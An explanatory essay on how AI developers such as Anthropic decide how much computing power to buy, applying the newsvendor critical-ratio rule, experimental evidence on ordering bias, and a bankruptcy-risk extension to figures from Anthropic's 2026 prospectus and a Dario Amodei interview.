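# How the costs of buying too much or too little computing power shape AI developers' forecasts

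## How AI developers buy computing power and what they say about it

AI developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. They need compute, which includes specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers both. They have to order most of it a year or two before they can use it, without knowing how much customers will want. A developer that orders too much owes money for machines no customer is paying for, and can go bankrupt if it has no other income. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away and has less compute to train its next model while its rivals train theirs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this a "hellish demand prediction problem" in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

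### What a developer buys, and how long it takes to arrive

Anthropic's prospectus gives an unusually detailed record of this buying. The company had to publish it (on a US form called an "S-1") when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Anthropic rents finished capacity from cloud companies, which own data centres, and also leases chips directly, leases data centre space and signs contracts for power. It builds very little itself. According to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

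Buyers can get computing capacity that is already running within weeks, but they wait much longer for new capacity. Anthropic signed for space in SpaceX's Colossus data centres in May 2026 and began using it that month. For new capacity, Anthropic told investors that it procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. According to the investment firm inter.capital, it agreed in April 2026 to take about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU chips through the chip designer Broadcom, for use from 2027 to 2031. (The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and Amodei's rough figure in the Patel interview was $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt.) Buildings take longer still. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a July 2026 filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf for a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts in Kentucky, which TeraWulf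 will hand over in stages across 2027 and 2028.

Anthropic handles these different waits by committing to the building early and to the chips late. This delays the larger expense, the chips, until the company knows more about demand. However, it means the longest commitments are the ones it makes first. Some of its power and facility agreements run for 20 years with payments that rise annually, and it bears the fuel costs with no cap, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five years. Global Data Center Hub points out that the power contract will outlast several generations of hardware.

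### What the contracts oblige the buyer to pay

Pay-as-you-go is the arrangement that commits the customer to the least. The cloud company publishes a price per chip-hour, and the customer pays for what it uses. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes this as a common pricing model, but adds that large buyers usually negotiate other terms, typically a minimum annual spend in exchange for dedicated capacity and support. A pay-as-you-go customer doesn't pay for unused capacity when demand is lower than expected, but it has no guarantee of getting more chips when demand jumps, since they may all be in use.

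Amazon lets customers reserve chips for a future date and may charge for them even if they sit idle. *Dynamic Cloud Service-Capacity Deployment with Costly Response Readiness* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) uses this example to distinguish the cost of capacity from the cost of staying ready to add it quickly. In the paper's model, a firm launching an AI product pays for the two separately, and it can make sense for the firm to pay for readiness while deploying no capacity.

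Take-or-pay contracts require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft work this way, but Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity. Anthropic can therefore pay later if a data centre is late, but not if it has too few customers.

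Other contracts can be ended early. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under agreements that run to May 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). By November 2026 Anthropic had two such arrangements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, worked out from the amended prospectus that SpaceX could give notice on the first arrangement from January 2027, which is before much of the capacity meant to replace it arrives. An exit clause protects the buyer against a surplus, but if the seller can use it too, the buyer also risks a shortage, and SpaceX could use the machines for its own AI model, Grok.

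A further $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depend on other parties' financing, buildings or approvals, or carry termination rights. When demand has exceeded the compute it signed for in advance, the company has bought short-term compute at higher prices, including $5.0 billion of it in a single quarter. That premium is about the most direct measure available of the cost of ordering too little.

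### Serving customers and doing research

Developers use compute to answer customers' requests, which the industry calls inference, and to do research, mostly training new models. The same machines can largely do either. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs across four families of chips and several cloud companies.

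This gives a developer some protection against a bad forecast, which Amodei illustrated for Patel with a toy model. A company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to split it evenly between customers and research. The $50 billion that serves customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes $50 billion after paying for all its compute. If his ratio of three dollars of revenue per dollar of serving compute holds at other levels of demand, and customers want only $25 billion worth, revenue is $75 billion and the company loses $25 billion, but its researchers get $75 billion of compute. If customers want $70 billion worth, revenue is $210 billion and profit is $110 billion, but research gets only $30 billion of compute. Amodei said a developer that underestimates demand is "very profitable but [has] no compute for research".

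Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The toy model does not predict this split. Over the same period, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and, by its own account, more customer demand than compute. In 2025, its compute bill had been 160 percent of revenue. If research got only the compute that customers left over, its share should have been shrinking towards nothing. Instead the company seems to have protected that share, presumably because a developer that stops training has nothing competitive to sell a year later.

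Patel argued that if AI systems can speed up AI research, researchers could put spare compute to use, so a developer who believes in fast progress should want far more of it. Amodei replied that research has sharply diminishing returns. Raising research's share of a large compute budget from 50 to 70 percent multiplies research compute by only 1.4, and he thought the extra money would do more good serving customers or hiring engineers. They disagree about how steeply those returns fall, which outsiders can't observe. The answer affects the cost of buying too much compute, because a surplus costs a developer less when its researchers can make good use of it.

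### Five things that news reports run together

A sentence like "Anthropic expects to need five gigawatts" could mean at least five different things, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Outsiders almost never learn someone's private belief, meaning what that person actually expects. The closest they have come was in the interview of 13 February 2026, when Patel guessed that Anthropic might be spending $100 billion a year on compute by 2027 or 2028, in a market worth $200 billion. Amodei would not give exact figures for Anthropic but said "these numbers are too small". It isn't clear whether he meant the spending, the market or both, and because he was speaking to an audience, the remark may not fully reflect his private belief.

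In the same conversation, Amodei described a scenario in which a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems that together match a nation of top experts, arrives in 2028. He put that date at the slow end of what he found plausible.

Short-range revenue forecasts can be checked. Anthropic reportedly projected $10.9 billion in revenue for the second quarter of 2026. That figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary that the trading platform Augment compiled from press reports. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, about 6 percent higher. Nobody can yet check Amodei's prediction to Patel that AI revenue will very probably reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

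The public hears AI developers' stated forecasts, meaning the predictions they give to other people, which may or may not match what they privately believe.

A capacity target is the amount of compute a company announces it will have, and a commitment is a contract to pay. In April 2026, Anthropic announced up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. At Amodei's $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, $100 billion would pay for roughly one gigawatt for the decade, or all five for about two years. Amazon's own chips may well cost less than his round number, and the pledge is a minimum, but a reader who treats the 5 gigawatts as money already promised will overestimate the commitment several times over.

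Anthropic's prospectus includes an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU compute between 2028 and 2031, but the company leaves it out of its table of commitments. Forlini includes it in a total of $542 billion to $567 billion in commitments. Other reporters included different items in their totals, and an amendment on 10 November brought the company's purchase and lease obligations to $900.9 billion. Such totals are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each one includes.

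### Who can survive a wrong order

The damage from buying too much or too little computing power depends heavily on the buyer. Independent developers, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, make nearly all their money from AI models and rent most of their computing power. Cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft own the data centres, earn large profits from other businesses, and can use spare machines for their own products or rent them out. A few firms fall between these groups, such as SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI and trains Grok in the same complex that it rents to Anthropic.

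An independent developer has to pay fixed bills from an income that varies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by use, and that much of its revenue comes from contracts that customers can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. The company is trying to move customers onto multi-year deals with fixed minimums. As of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come.

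Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its bill for the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, so Anthropic could pay that even if it lost all its customers. But the cash would not last long, because its obligations through 2030 total $451.6 billion, an average of more than $100 billion a year. The danger is therefore a couple of years away, which is also where the forecasts are worst. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported a similar warning from Amodei that a growth forecast off by a single year is enough to bankrupt the company.

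Companies with strong credit sometimes help weaker ones borrow. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion that a financing vehicle borrowed to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. In a panel that The Information ran as sponsored content, an executive of the cloud firm Nebius said that Meta had promised to buy any chips Nebius could not sell, which let Nebius borrow on Meta's credit. Anthropic's cloud suppliers are also its investors, customers and competitors, so they would share in the losses if it failed, but in a shortage they would have reasons to serve themselves first.

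### Forecasts as a row of cards

A forecast of demand can be expressed as a probability distribution, which shows the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. A simple distribution might consist of a hundred equally likely figures for the compute that a developer's customers will want in two years, sorted from smallest to largest. The median is the middle of the list, with fifty figures on either side; say it is 4 gigawatts. A quantile marks any point in the list in the same way, so if ninety figures are below 14 gigawatts, the 90 percent quantile is 14 gigawatts. The mean is the average of all hundred figures. Here it might be about 6 gigawatts, because a few very large figures raise the mean but barely affect the median.

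Growth forecasts often have this lopsided shape, since demand can multiply several times over but cannot fall below zero. Two people could therefore correctly summarize the same row as "4" and "6", one giving the median and the other the mean. A buyer also has to pick one figure from the row. The best choice may be neither of these, and it depends on what a missing gigawatt costs compared with an idle one.

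## How the cost of too much and too little sets the best order

Operations researchers call this choice the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Leftover papers are worthless by evening, and a seller who runs out loses the profit on each later customer. A developer ordering compute two years ahead faces the same decision, but waits longer to learn the demand and spends far more.

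### From bank reserves to inventories

*125 years of inventory management, 100 years of EOQ*, a history of the field, credits the economist Edgeworth's 1888 paper *The mathematical theory of banking* as the first publication on this problem. Edgeworth asked how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals. Cash in the vault earns no interest, but a bank that runs out cannot pay its depositors. Because the total withdrawn by many separate customers roughly follows a bell curve, he could calculate how large the reserve had to be.

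The modern version comes from *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951), which the economists and mathematicians Arrow, Harris and Marschak wrote at a logistics conference of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They wanted a method that would work for a hospital or a navy depot as well as a shop. Some earlier writers had picked a probability of meeting all demand, say 95 percent, and stocked enough to achieve it. Arrow and colleagues pointed out that any such probability implies a judgement about how bad a shortage would be. They made that judgement explicit by including a "depletion penalty" in the calculation, which is what the organisation would pay to fill a request it could not meet. The penalty can be very high, as in their example of Richard III offering his kingdom for a horse.

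### Adding one unit at a time

An exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the rule with small numbers. A shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80, and can always sell leftovers in January for $40. Running one short therefore costs the shop $25 of profit, and having one too many costs it $15. The shop estimates a 20 percent chance of selling five ornaments, 25 percent for six, 30 percent for seven and 25 percent for eight.

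The shop should buy a seventh but not an eighth. There is a 55 percent chance that at least seven customers come, so the expected gain from the seventh is 0.55 × $25, or $13.75, and the expected loss is 0.45 × $15, or $6.75. The eighth has only a 25 percent chance of selling before Christmas, so its expected gain is $6.25 and its expected loss is $11.25.

The same steps work for any quantity. Suppose the order already contains q units, and write F(q) for the probability that demand turns out to be q or less. One more unit finds a customer with probability 1 − F(q), which saves the buyer the shortage cost (textbooks call it the underage cost). With probability F(q) the extra unit sits idle, and the buyer loses the surplus cost (the overage cost). The buyer should keep adding units as long as

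(1 − F(q)) × shortage cost > F(q) × surplus cost.

Each added unit is less likely to find a customer than the one before, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows until they meet. At that point the expected gain from one more unit equals its expected loss, and rearranging gives

F(q) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost).

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, and the best order is the forecast's quantile at that ratio. If the two costs are equal, the ratio is one half and the buyer should order the median. If a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, the ratio is two thirds, and the buyer with a row of a hundred cards should choose the 67th. The formula doesn't use the mean. Two companies with identical forecasts can both be right to place very different orders if their costs differ.

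### Three dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute

Suppose a developer pays $1 for a unit of compute and earns $3 from each unit its customers use, which is the ratio in Amodei's toy model. Its median forecast is that customers will want 100 units. The forecast is lognormal, meaning that the natural logarithm of demand follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. The developer therefore thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that demand will fall between 45 and 223 units. Mean demand in this forecast is 138 units.

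Each missing unit costs the developer $2 in lost profit, and each idle unit costs $1. The critical ratio is therefore 2/3, and the best order is about 141 units, 41 percent more than the developer's median forecast. With that order, the developer will have idle machines two times out of three. An outsider who later sees them can't conclude from that that the developer forecast or ordered badly.

Ordering the median of 100 instead of the best order of 141 would lower expected profit from about $147 to about $138. Expected profit changes slowly around the best order, so fairly large departures from it can cost little.

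Now suppose researchers can use idle compute, and the developer values each unit they use at 50 cents. An idle unit then costs only 50 cents, the critical ratio rises to 2 / 2.5, or 0.8, and the best order is about 196 units. The developer orders almost twice its median forecast, even though its demand forecast hasn't changed.

The table below gives the best order for several margins and three degrees of uncertainty, with median demand always 100. Demand has a two-thirds chance of falling between 67 and 149 when the log standard deviation is 0.4, and between 30 and 332 when it is 1.2.

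| Revenue from a used unit costing $1 | Critical ratio | Best order, log s.d. 0.4 | Best order, log s.d. 0.8 | Best order, log s.d. 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 0.20 | 71 | 51 | 36 |
| $1.50 | 0.33 | 84 | 71 | 60 |
| $2 | 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $3 | 0.67 | 119 | 141 | 168 |
| $3, idle unit worth 50 cents | 0.80 | 140 | 196 | 275 |

More uncertainty moves the best order further from the median in the same direction. A developer that becomes less sure should order more if its ratio is above one half and less if its ratio is below one half.

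When buying too little costs more than buying too much, greater uncertainty raises the best order if the median is fixed, but can lower it if the mean is fixed. If a company's planners forecast a mean of 138, raising the log standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.2 lowers the median to 67 and the best order from 141 to about 112. Although the new order is a larger percentage above the median, it is smaller than the old one. Anyone who argues that uncertainty justifies buying more compute has to say whether the median or the mean is fixed.

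Margins matter more than uncertainty because they can move the best order from above the median to below it. At $2 of revenue per unit, there is no reason to order above the median, and at $1.50 the best order is 71 units. The danger for a developer is that margins fall after it orders. If it buys 141 units expecting $3 of revenue on each, and a price war cuts that to $1.50, its expected profit is about $3, compared with about $23 if it had ordered 71.

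### What an idle chip is worth

The surplus cost is what the developer paid for an idle unit, minus the value of the best use still available for it. In the example, changing that value from nothing to 50 cents changed the best order by 55 units of compute, so it matters which value is more realistic.

Idle chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more work for the money. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks this improvement using figures from the research group Epoch AI. The chart counts only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling, so it understates an old chip's disadvantage wherever newer chips need less power for the same work. Unlike an unsold newspaper, which loses all its value in a day, an idle chip loses its value over several years, and the number of years is disputed.

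Rental prices are the best evidence of how much a company can recover on computing power it doesn't need. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, an index by the research firm SemiAnalysis put the rent of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.83 in February 2026. A company that had leased H100s on a long contract at the first price and had to sublet them at the second would have recovered 43 cents of each dollar of rent, close to the 50 cents in the example.

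However, H100 rents fell less steeply than investors had feared. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers until late 2025 expected rents to sink as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, arrived. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, which they thought was far too long. Rents recovered in 2026, and customers booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September of that year. By mid-October one index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. A developer with spare chips should expect a price nearer the transaction figure, and probably less if it has to sell in a hurry.

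SpaceX shows how well resale can go. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg's report that delayed links and mismatched chips made it hard to connect the Colossus 1 data centre to SpaceX's other sites, so SpaceX rented it to Anthropic. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and Elon Musk warned that this might be more profitable than developing new AI. For SpaceX, the cost of having too many chips was about zero, and possibly negative.

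But SpaceX was selling into a shortage. The price a developer can get for idle chips depends on why they are idle. If its own models have fallen behind, its rivals are probably busy and will pay well for the machines. If customers want less AI than everyone expected, every developer has spare capacity at once and the resale price collapses. A buyer who orders 196 units because it expects to recover 50 cents on each idle one, and then recovers nothing, has an expected profit of about $135, compared with $147 for the more cautious order of 141. Large surpluses are more likely in an industry-wide slump, so the resale value used in the formula should be lower than the average rental price suggests.

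Research is a more dependable use of idle compute because it needs no outside buyer. Amodei and Patel disagreed about how quickly researchers run out of good uses for more compute, and the best order depends heavily on the answer. In the example, suppose researchers get 50 cents of value from each of the first 50 idle units and nothing from any beyond that. The best order is then about 152 units, much closer to the 141 of a developer with no use for idle compute than to the 196 of a developer whose researchers can put any amount to good use. Patel's view of research supports an order near 196, and Amodei's supports one not far above 141.

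Contract terms also limit the surplus cost. Anthropic's first arrangement with SpaceX has a 90-day exit clause, so Anthropic risks only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion at the full rate. It cannot exit its take-or-pay contracts this way. A developer can therefore have a high critical ratio for one block of compute and a low one for another. It makes sense to cover likely demand with long, cheap contracts and unlikely demand with short ones that the developer can drop.

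### What people order in laboratories

Even people who know the rule seem to find it hard to follow when they order. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, asked 34 MBA students at Duke University to sell an imaginary product. A computer error spoiled one student's data. Each unit sold for 12 francs, an experimental currency, and leftovers were worthless. The students knew that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. For 15 rounds each unit cost them 3 francs, which makes the critical ratio 0.75 and the best order 225. For another 15 rounds it cost 9 francs, which makes the ratio 0.25 and the best order 75.

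On average the students ordered 177 when the cost was low and the margin high, and 134 when the cost was high and the margin low. Both figures lie between average demand, 150, and the best order for that cost, a pattern researchers now call the pull to the centre. The average order was only 36 percent of the way from average demand to the best order at the high margin, and 21 percent at the low margin. The students didn't get closer to the best order over time, even though they learned the actual demand and their profit after every round. Their average order earned about 5 percent less than the maximum expected profit at the high margin and 61 percent less at the low margin.

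Schweitzer and Cachon could rule out several explanations because people ordered too little in one condition and too much in the other. Someone who dislikes risk or waste will order too little in both, and someone who hates turning customers away will order too much in both. Prospect theory, in which people play safe with gains but gamble to avoid losses, could still explain the errors. To test it, Schweitzer and Cachon ran the experiment with 44 other students and gave some of them a demand between 901 and 1,200, so that no sensible order could lose money. Orders were still too close to average demand, averaging 1,093 where 1,125 was best and 1,022 where 975 was best, though all 44 students had taken a course that covered the newsvendor problem. The two remaining explanations were that people start from average demand and adjust too little, or that they dislike the gap between their order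 and actual demand.

The result has held up well. *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes two 2021 repeats of the first experiment, with 40 participants each. The average orders were 196 and 131 at Cornell University, and 178 and 135 at the University of Texas at Dallas. The report also cites earlier studies that found the same pattern in professional purchasing managers and in sessions of a hundred rounds. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) confirmed the effect across 24 papers. Doubling the payoffs did not remove it in the experiments of *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect*, which attributes it to people giving too much weight to recent rounds and to the profits of orders they actually placed.

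These are averages, and Lau, Hasija and Bearden (2014), in *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered*, objected that researchers had tested the claim only on groups, while individuals vary widely. This matters because a handful of executives place the largest orders for computing power, and one of them could easily be an exception.

Practice helps if there is enough of it. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, the economist Cary Deck and co-authors let people change their order at any moment while new demand figures arrived every few seconds. Participants saw hundreds of outcomes in a short session, and their orders moved towards the optimum. In slower experiments, one lucky outcome can reinforce a bad strategy, according to Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*. An AI developer is in a much worse position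 to learn than participants in even the slower experiments, because it places a few enormous orders, waits a year or more to see how each one turned out, and by then is selling a different product.

So there is some reason to expect developers to order closer to the middle of their forecasts than the rule recommends. It is not clear how much closer, because the mean and median of their forecasts can differ, whereas in the Duke experiments they were the same. In the running example the mean is 138, so a developer that anchors on it will order almost exactly the best amount, 141, by coincidence. If it anchors on the median and adjusts by the students' 36 percent, it will order about 115. The only evidence from a real company that Schweitzer and Cachon discuss is a 1996 study by Fisher and Raman, which found that managers at a fashion manufacturer systematically ordered less than a newsvendor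 algorithm would have. The algorithm raised profits by about 60 percent.

### What the rule leaves out

Arrow and colleagues acknowledged their simplifications. In their model, the buyer knows the distribution of demand and controls only the size of the order. It can't change its selling price, advertise, or bargain with customers and competitors. An AI developer can do all of these things, and when it runs short it can recover part of the shortage cost by raising prices or capping how much each customer uses. It also doesn't know the distribution of demand. The 0.8 in the example is a guess, and a developer in a market a few years old has very little history to check its own guess against.

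The price of compute is fixed at $1 a unit in the example, but a developer that runs short can sometimes buy more at the last minute. If it can always get the missing units for $2, it still makes the sale, so a shortage costs it $1 a unit instead of $2. The critical ratio drops to one half, and the best order is the median, 100. A reliable market in short-term compute is a strong reason to order less in advance. In 2026 the market was unreliable because months of future capacity were already booked, so this reason was weak.

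The newsvendor also sells for a single day, whereas data centre leases last for years. If demand is growing fast, a unit that sits idle this year may have a customer next year, so the developer loses only one year's rent on it, which raises the ratio. If demand stalls, the developer pays for the same idle unit every year. According to *125 years of inventory management, 100 years of EOQ*, the same ratio of costs also governs the standard policies for stock that the buyer keeps replenishing, so repeated ordering doesn't by itself overturn the rule.

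Compute also differs from stock such as newspapers because customers don't use it up, a difference that Zhou and colleagues build into their model of AI product launches. When capacity exceeds demand, the firm learns exactly how much customers wanted, but when capacity runs out, it learns only that they wanted at least that much. Ordering too little therefore makes a developer's next forecast worse, which gives it a small additional reason to order more than it otherwise would.

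The model also leaves out rivals. A customer the developer turns away may sign up with a competitor and stay there. Arrow and colleagues sketched a version in which disappointed customers leave the market and shrink the next period's demand. If each unserved unit costs the developer an extra $1 in future business, the ratio in the example rises to 0.75 and the best order to about 172. But nobody in that version reacts to the developer's order, and a competing AI company surely would.

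The rule maximises average profit, so a dollar lost cancels a dollar gained even when the loss would close the company. A developer that orders 141 units can't cover its compute bill from revenue if demand is below 47 units, which has a probability of about 17 percent. If it orders 196, the threshold rises to 65 and the probability to about 30 percent. The larger order was best because idle compute had research value, but that value doesn't provide cash to pay the bill.

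## Why the risk of bankruptcy lowers the order

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Patel why Anthropic was buying less compute than its growth seemed to justify (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the three previous years and was roughly $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a company that trusted this trend would have had to sign almost immediately for $1 trillion of compute a year starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over five years. Amodei said he couldn't do that, because Anthropic would go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

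### Redoing Amodei's arithmetic

At fivefold annual growth, revenue of $10 billion becomes $50 billion and then $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill. If that growth continued through 2028, Anthropic would take in about $620 billion that year and owe $1 trillion, leaving it about $380 billion short. By November, revenue would be coming in faster than the bill was adding up, but Anthropic would have had to find the $380 billion first.

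If tenfold growth arrives a year late, revenue is $100 billion a year when the bill starts. The company takes in about $390 billion during 2028, about $610 billion less than it owes. By comparison, Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total, according to Mowshowitz. In both cases the order would have looked right by the end of 2028, but the company would probably have failed before then.

Amodei added that revenue of "even $800 billion" would be fatal, which is harder to defend. A company growing tenfold a year gets from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, so the shortfall only matters if growth has nearly stopped. He also assumed that the company spends all its revenue on compute. In his toy model, $100 billion of compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order about $667 billion of compute, which it could pay for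 out of $800 billion but not out of $250 billion. A good margin protects a developer that overestimates revenue by a third, but an error in the growth rate can make the estimate four times too high.

The error is easy to make because revenue depends on both how fast the models improve and how fast businesses adopt them. Amodei was fairly sure that extremely capable models were one to two years away. He was much less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, and said it could take one year, two, or at a stretch five. He therefore chose an amount of compute that would take hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue to pay for, accepting that Anthropic could not serve everyone if tenfold growth continued. Patel thought this caution did not fit well with Amodei's expectations about AI progress.

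Later figures show how quickly growth can change. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, well ahead of the tenfold path for that date (about $42 billion). But it had grown 46.7 percent since the second quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and four quarters at that pace would multiply revenue by only 4.6. Annual growth thus fell from more than tenfold to slightly below fivefold within a few months, much less time than it takes to build a data centre. One quarter doesn't establish a trend, and the next could be faster.

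### Profit as a forecasting error

Anthropic had told investors it expected to become profitable in 2028. Patel found this odd, since 2028 might also be the best time to invest in AI, and asked whether the forecast meant that Anthropic was systematically buying too little compute. Amodei said no. As in his toy model, a developer makes a large profit when customers want more than it expected and a loss when they want less.

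In this account, a developer's profit partly reflects how wrong its demand forecast was. Amodei thought a developer that predicted demand exactly would still make a profit every year. This is because revenue covers the cost of all compute when the gross margin on serving customers is larger than research's share of that compute. In his toy model, the margin is 67 percent, because $50 billion of compute brings in $150 billion, and research takes 50 percent of compute. If research took 70 percent, revenue at the same margin would not cover the cost.

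Anthropic's figures roughly satisfy the condition. Kahn reports that it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of about 85 percent. Research took somewhat more than two thirds of its compute. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion. In the third quarter, after Anthropic had bought large amounts of expensive short-term compute, its compute costs rose to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, from 48 cents in the second, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. Unexpected demand can therefore reduce profit too, if the developer insists on serving it however much the extra compute costs.

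Amodei worries about the losses from an overestimate only when they are larger than the company can pay, since the company gets stronger models in return for smaller losses.

### Adding failure to the rule

The plain newsvendor rule doesn't distinguish a loss the developer can survive from one that bankrupts it. Including this difference takes two more numbers, the developer's cash, K, and the ruin cost, B. The ruin cost is what the developer's owners lose if the company closes, beyond the money lost on the order. Most of B is the value of the company's future.

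Write c for the cost of a unit of compute, r for the revenue from a unit that customers use, D for demand and q for the order. The company fails if its revenue and cash together don't cover the bill:

rD + K < cq.

This happens exactly when demand falls below (cq − K)/r, so the probability of failure is F((cq − K)/r), with F as in the plain rule.

One more unit of compute raises the bill by c, which raises the level of demand that the company needs to survive by c/r. The probability of failure goes up by c/r times f((cq − K)/r), where f is the probability density, roughly the chance that demand lands within a one-unit interval around that level. Each extra percentage point of failure costs the owners one percent of B. The best order is the one at which the expected gain from another unit just covers this extra risk:

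r(1 − F(q)) − c − B · f((cq − K)/r) · c/r = 0.

With B at zero the last term disappears and the plain rule comes back.

In the running example, where a unit costs $1 and earns $3 if used, a developer with no cash that places the plain order of 141 units has a 17 percent chance of being unable to pay. With $50 in cash, it fails only if demand is below about 30 units, which lowers the chance to about 7 percent. If it orders 196 units, the best order when idle units have research value, the chance is about 18 percent even with the $50.

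Now suppose failure costs the owners $300, about two years of expected profit at the plain order. The 141st unit had an expected gain of zero under the plain rule. Buying it also raises the chance of failure by about 0.18 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 54 cents, so the developer should not buy it. The same comparison for earlier units gives a best order of about 111. If failure costs $1,000, about seven years of profit, the best order is about 93 units, which is below the median forecast.

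A smaller order greatly reduces the chance of failure while giving up little expected profit. Ordering 111 units instead of 141 lowers expected profit from about $147 to about $142 and cuts the chance of failure from about 7 percent to about 2 percent. The developer also reports a loss less often, because revenue fails to cover the compute bill 11 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. A developer that fears bankruptcy will therefore be profitable more often than one that follows the plain rule, but it will also run short of compute more often.

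The amount of cash matters even more than the ruin cost. The table gives the best order at four levels of cash.

| Cash | Best order, no ruin cost | Best order, ruin cost $300 | Best order, ruin cost $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 141 | 96 | 62 |
| $50 | 141 | 111 | 93 |
| $100 | 141 | 132 | 125 |
| $150 | 141 | 141 | 141 |

A company that can pay the whole bill from cash can't go bankrupt, so it should order 141 no matter how much bankruptcy would cost it. Amazon and Google are close to this position because their other businesses could pay for idle machines. They could have the same forecast as Anthropic and still be right to buy 50% more computing power than Anthropic does.

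The second row is probably the closest to Anthropic's position. Anthropic's $131 billion of cash is about 29 percent of the $451.6 billion that EconoTimes reports the company will owe through 2030, while the $50 in that row is 35 percent of the bill for 141 units. The comparison is crude, because Anthropic will make many orders over those years and can raise more money between them.

Studies of ordinary businesses also find that the risk of bankruptcy lowers orders. *The Newsvendor Problem and Price-Only Contract When Bankruptcy Costs Exist* (2011) analyses a shop that borrows from a bank to buy stock. The bank charges a fair rate for the risk, and bankruptcy brings administrative costs, lost sales and the sale of collateral at low prices. The shop orders less than in the basic newsvendor model. The supplier also charges more as the shop gets richer, so it captures some of the benefit of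 the shop's extra cash. *Should Start-up Companies Be Cautious?* assumes that a start-up manufacturer aims to survive rather than to maximize profit, and finds that it should buy components more conservatively than an established one.

But survival can't be the only goal. In the running example, a developer with $50 could guarantee survival by ordering no more than 50 units, but it would then turn away customers in about four cases out of five.

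The failure condition is also too strict, because a real developer that can't pay a bill can renegotiate, sell new shares or find a buyer. Its investors have the most reason to help when demand is only delayed. In Amodei's fivefold case, the company that runs out of money has hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue and is still growing very fast. Somebody would surely want to rescue it, but raising the $380 billion it would need in one year would be difficult, since that is nearly three times what Anthropic has raised so far.

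### Idle compute that pays no bills

The value of research compute raises the best order much less when the developer could go bankrupt. Researchers can use idle machines to improve the developer's models, which may earn a great deal a year or two later, but the developer has to pay the cloud company this month.

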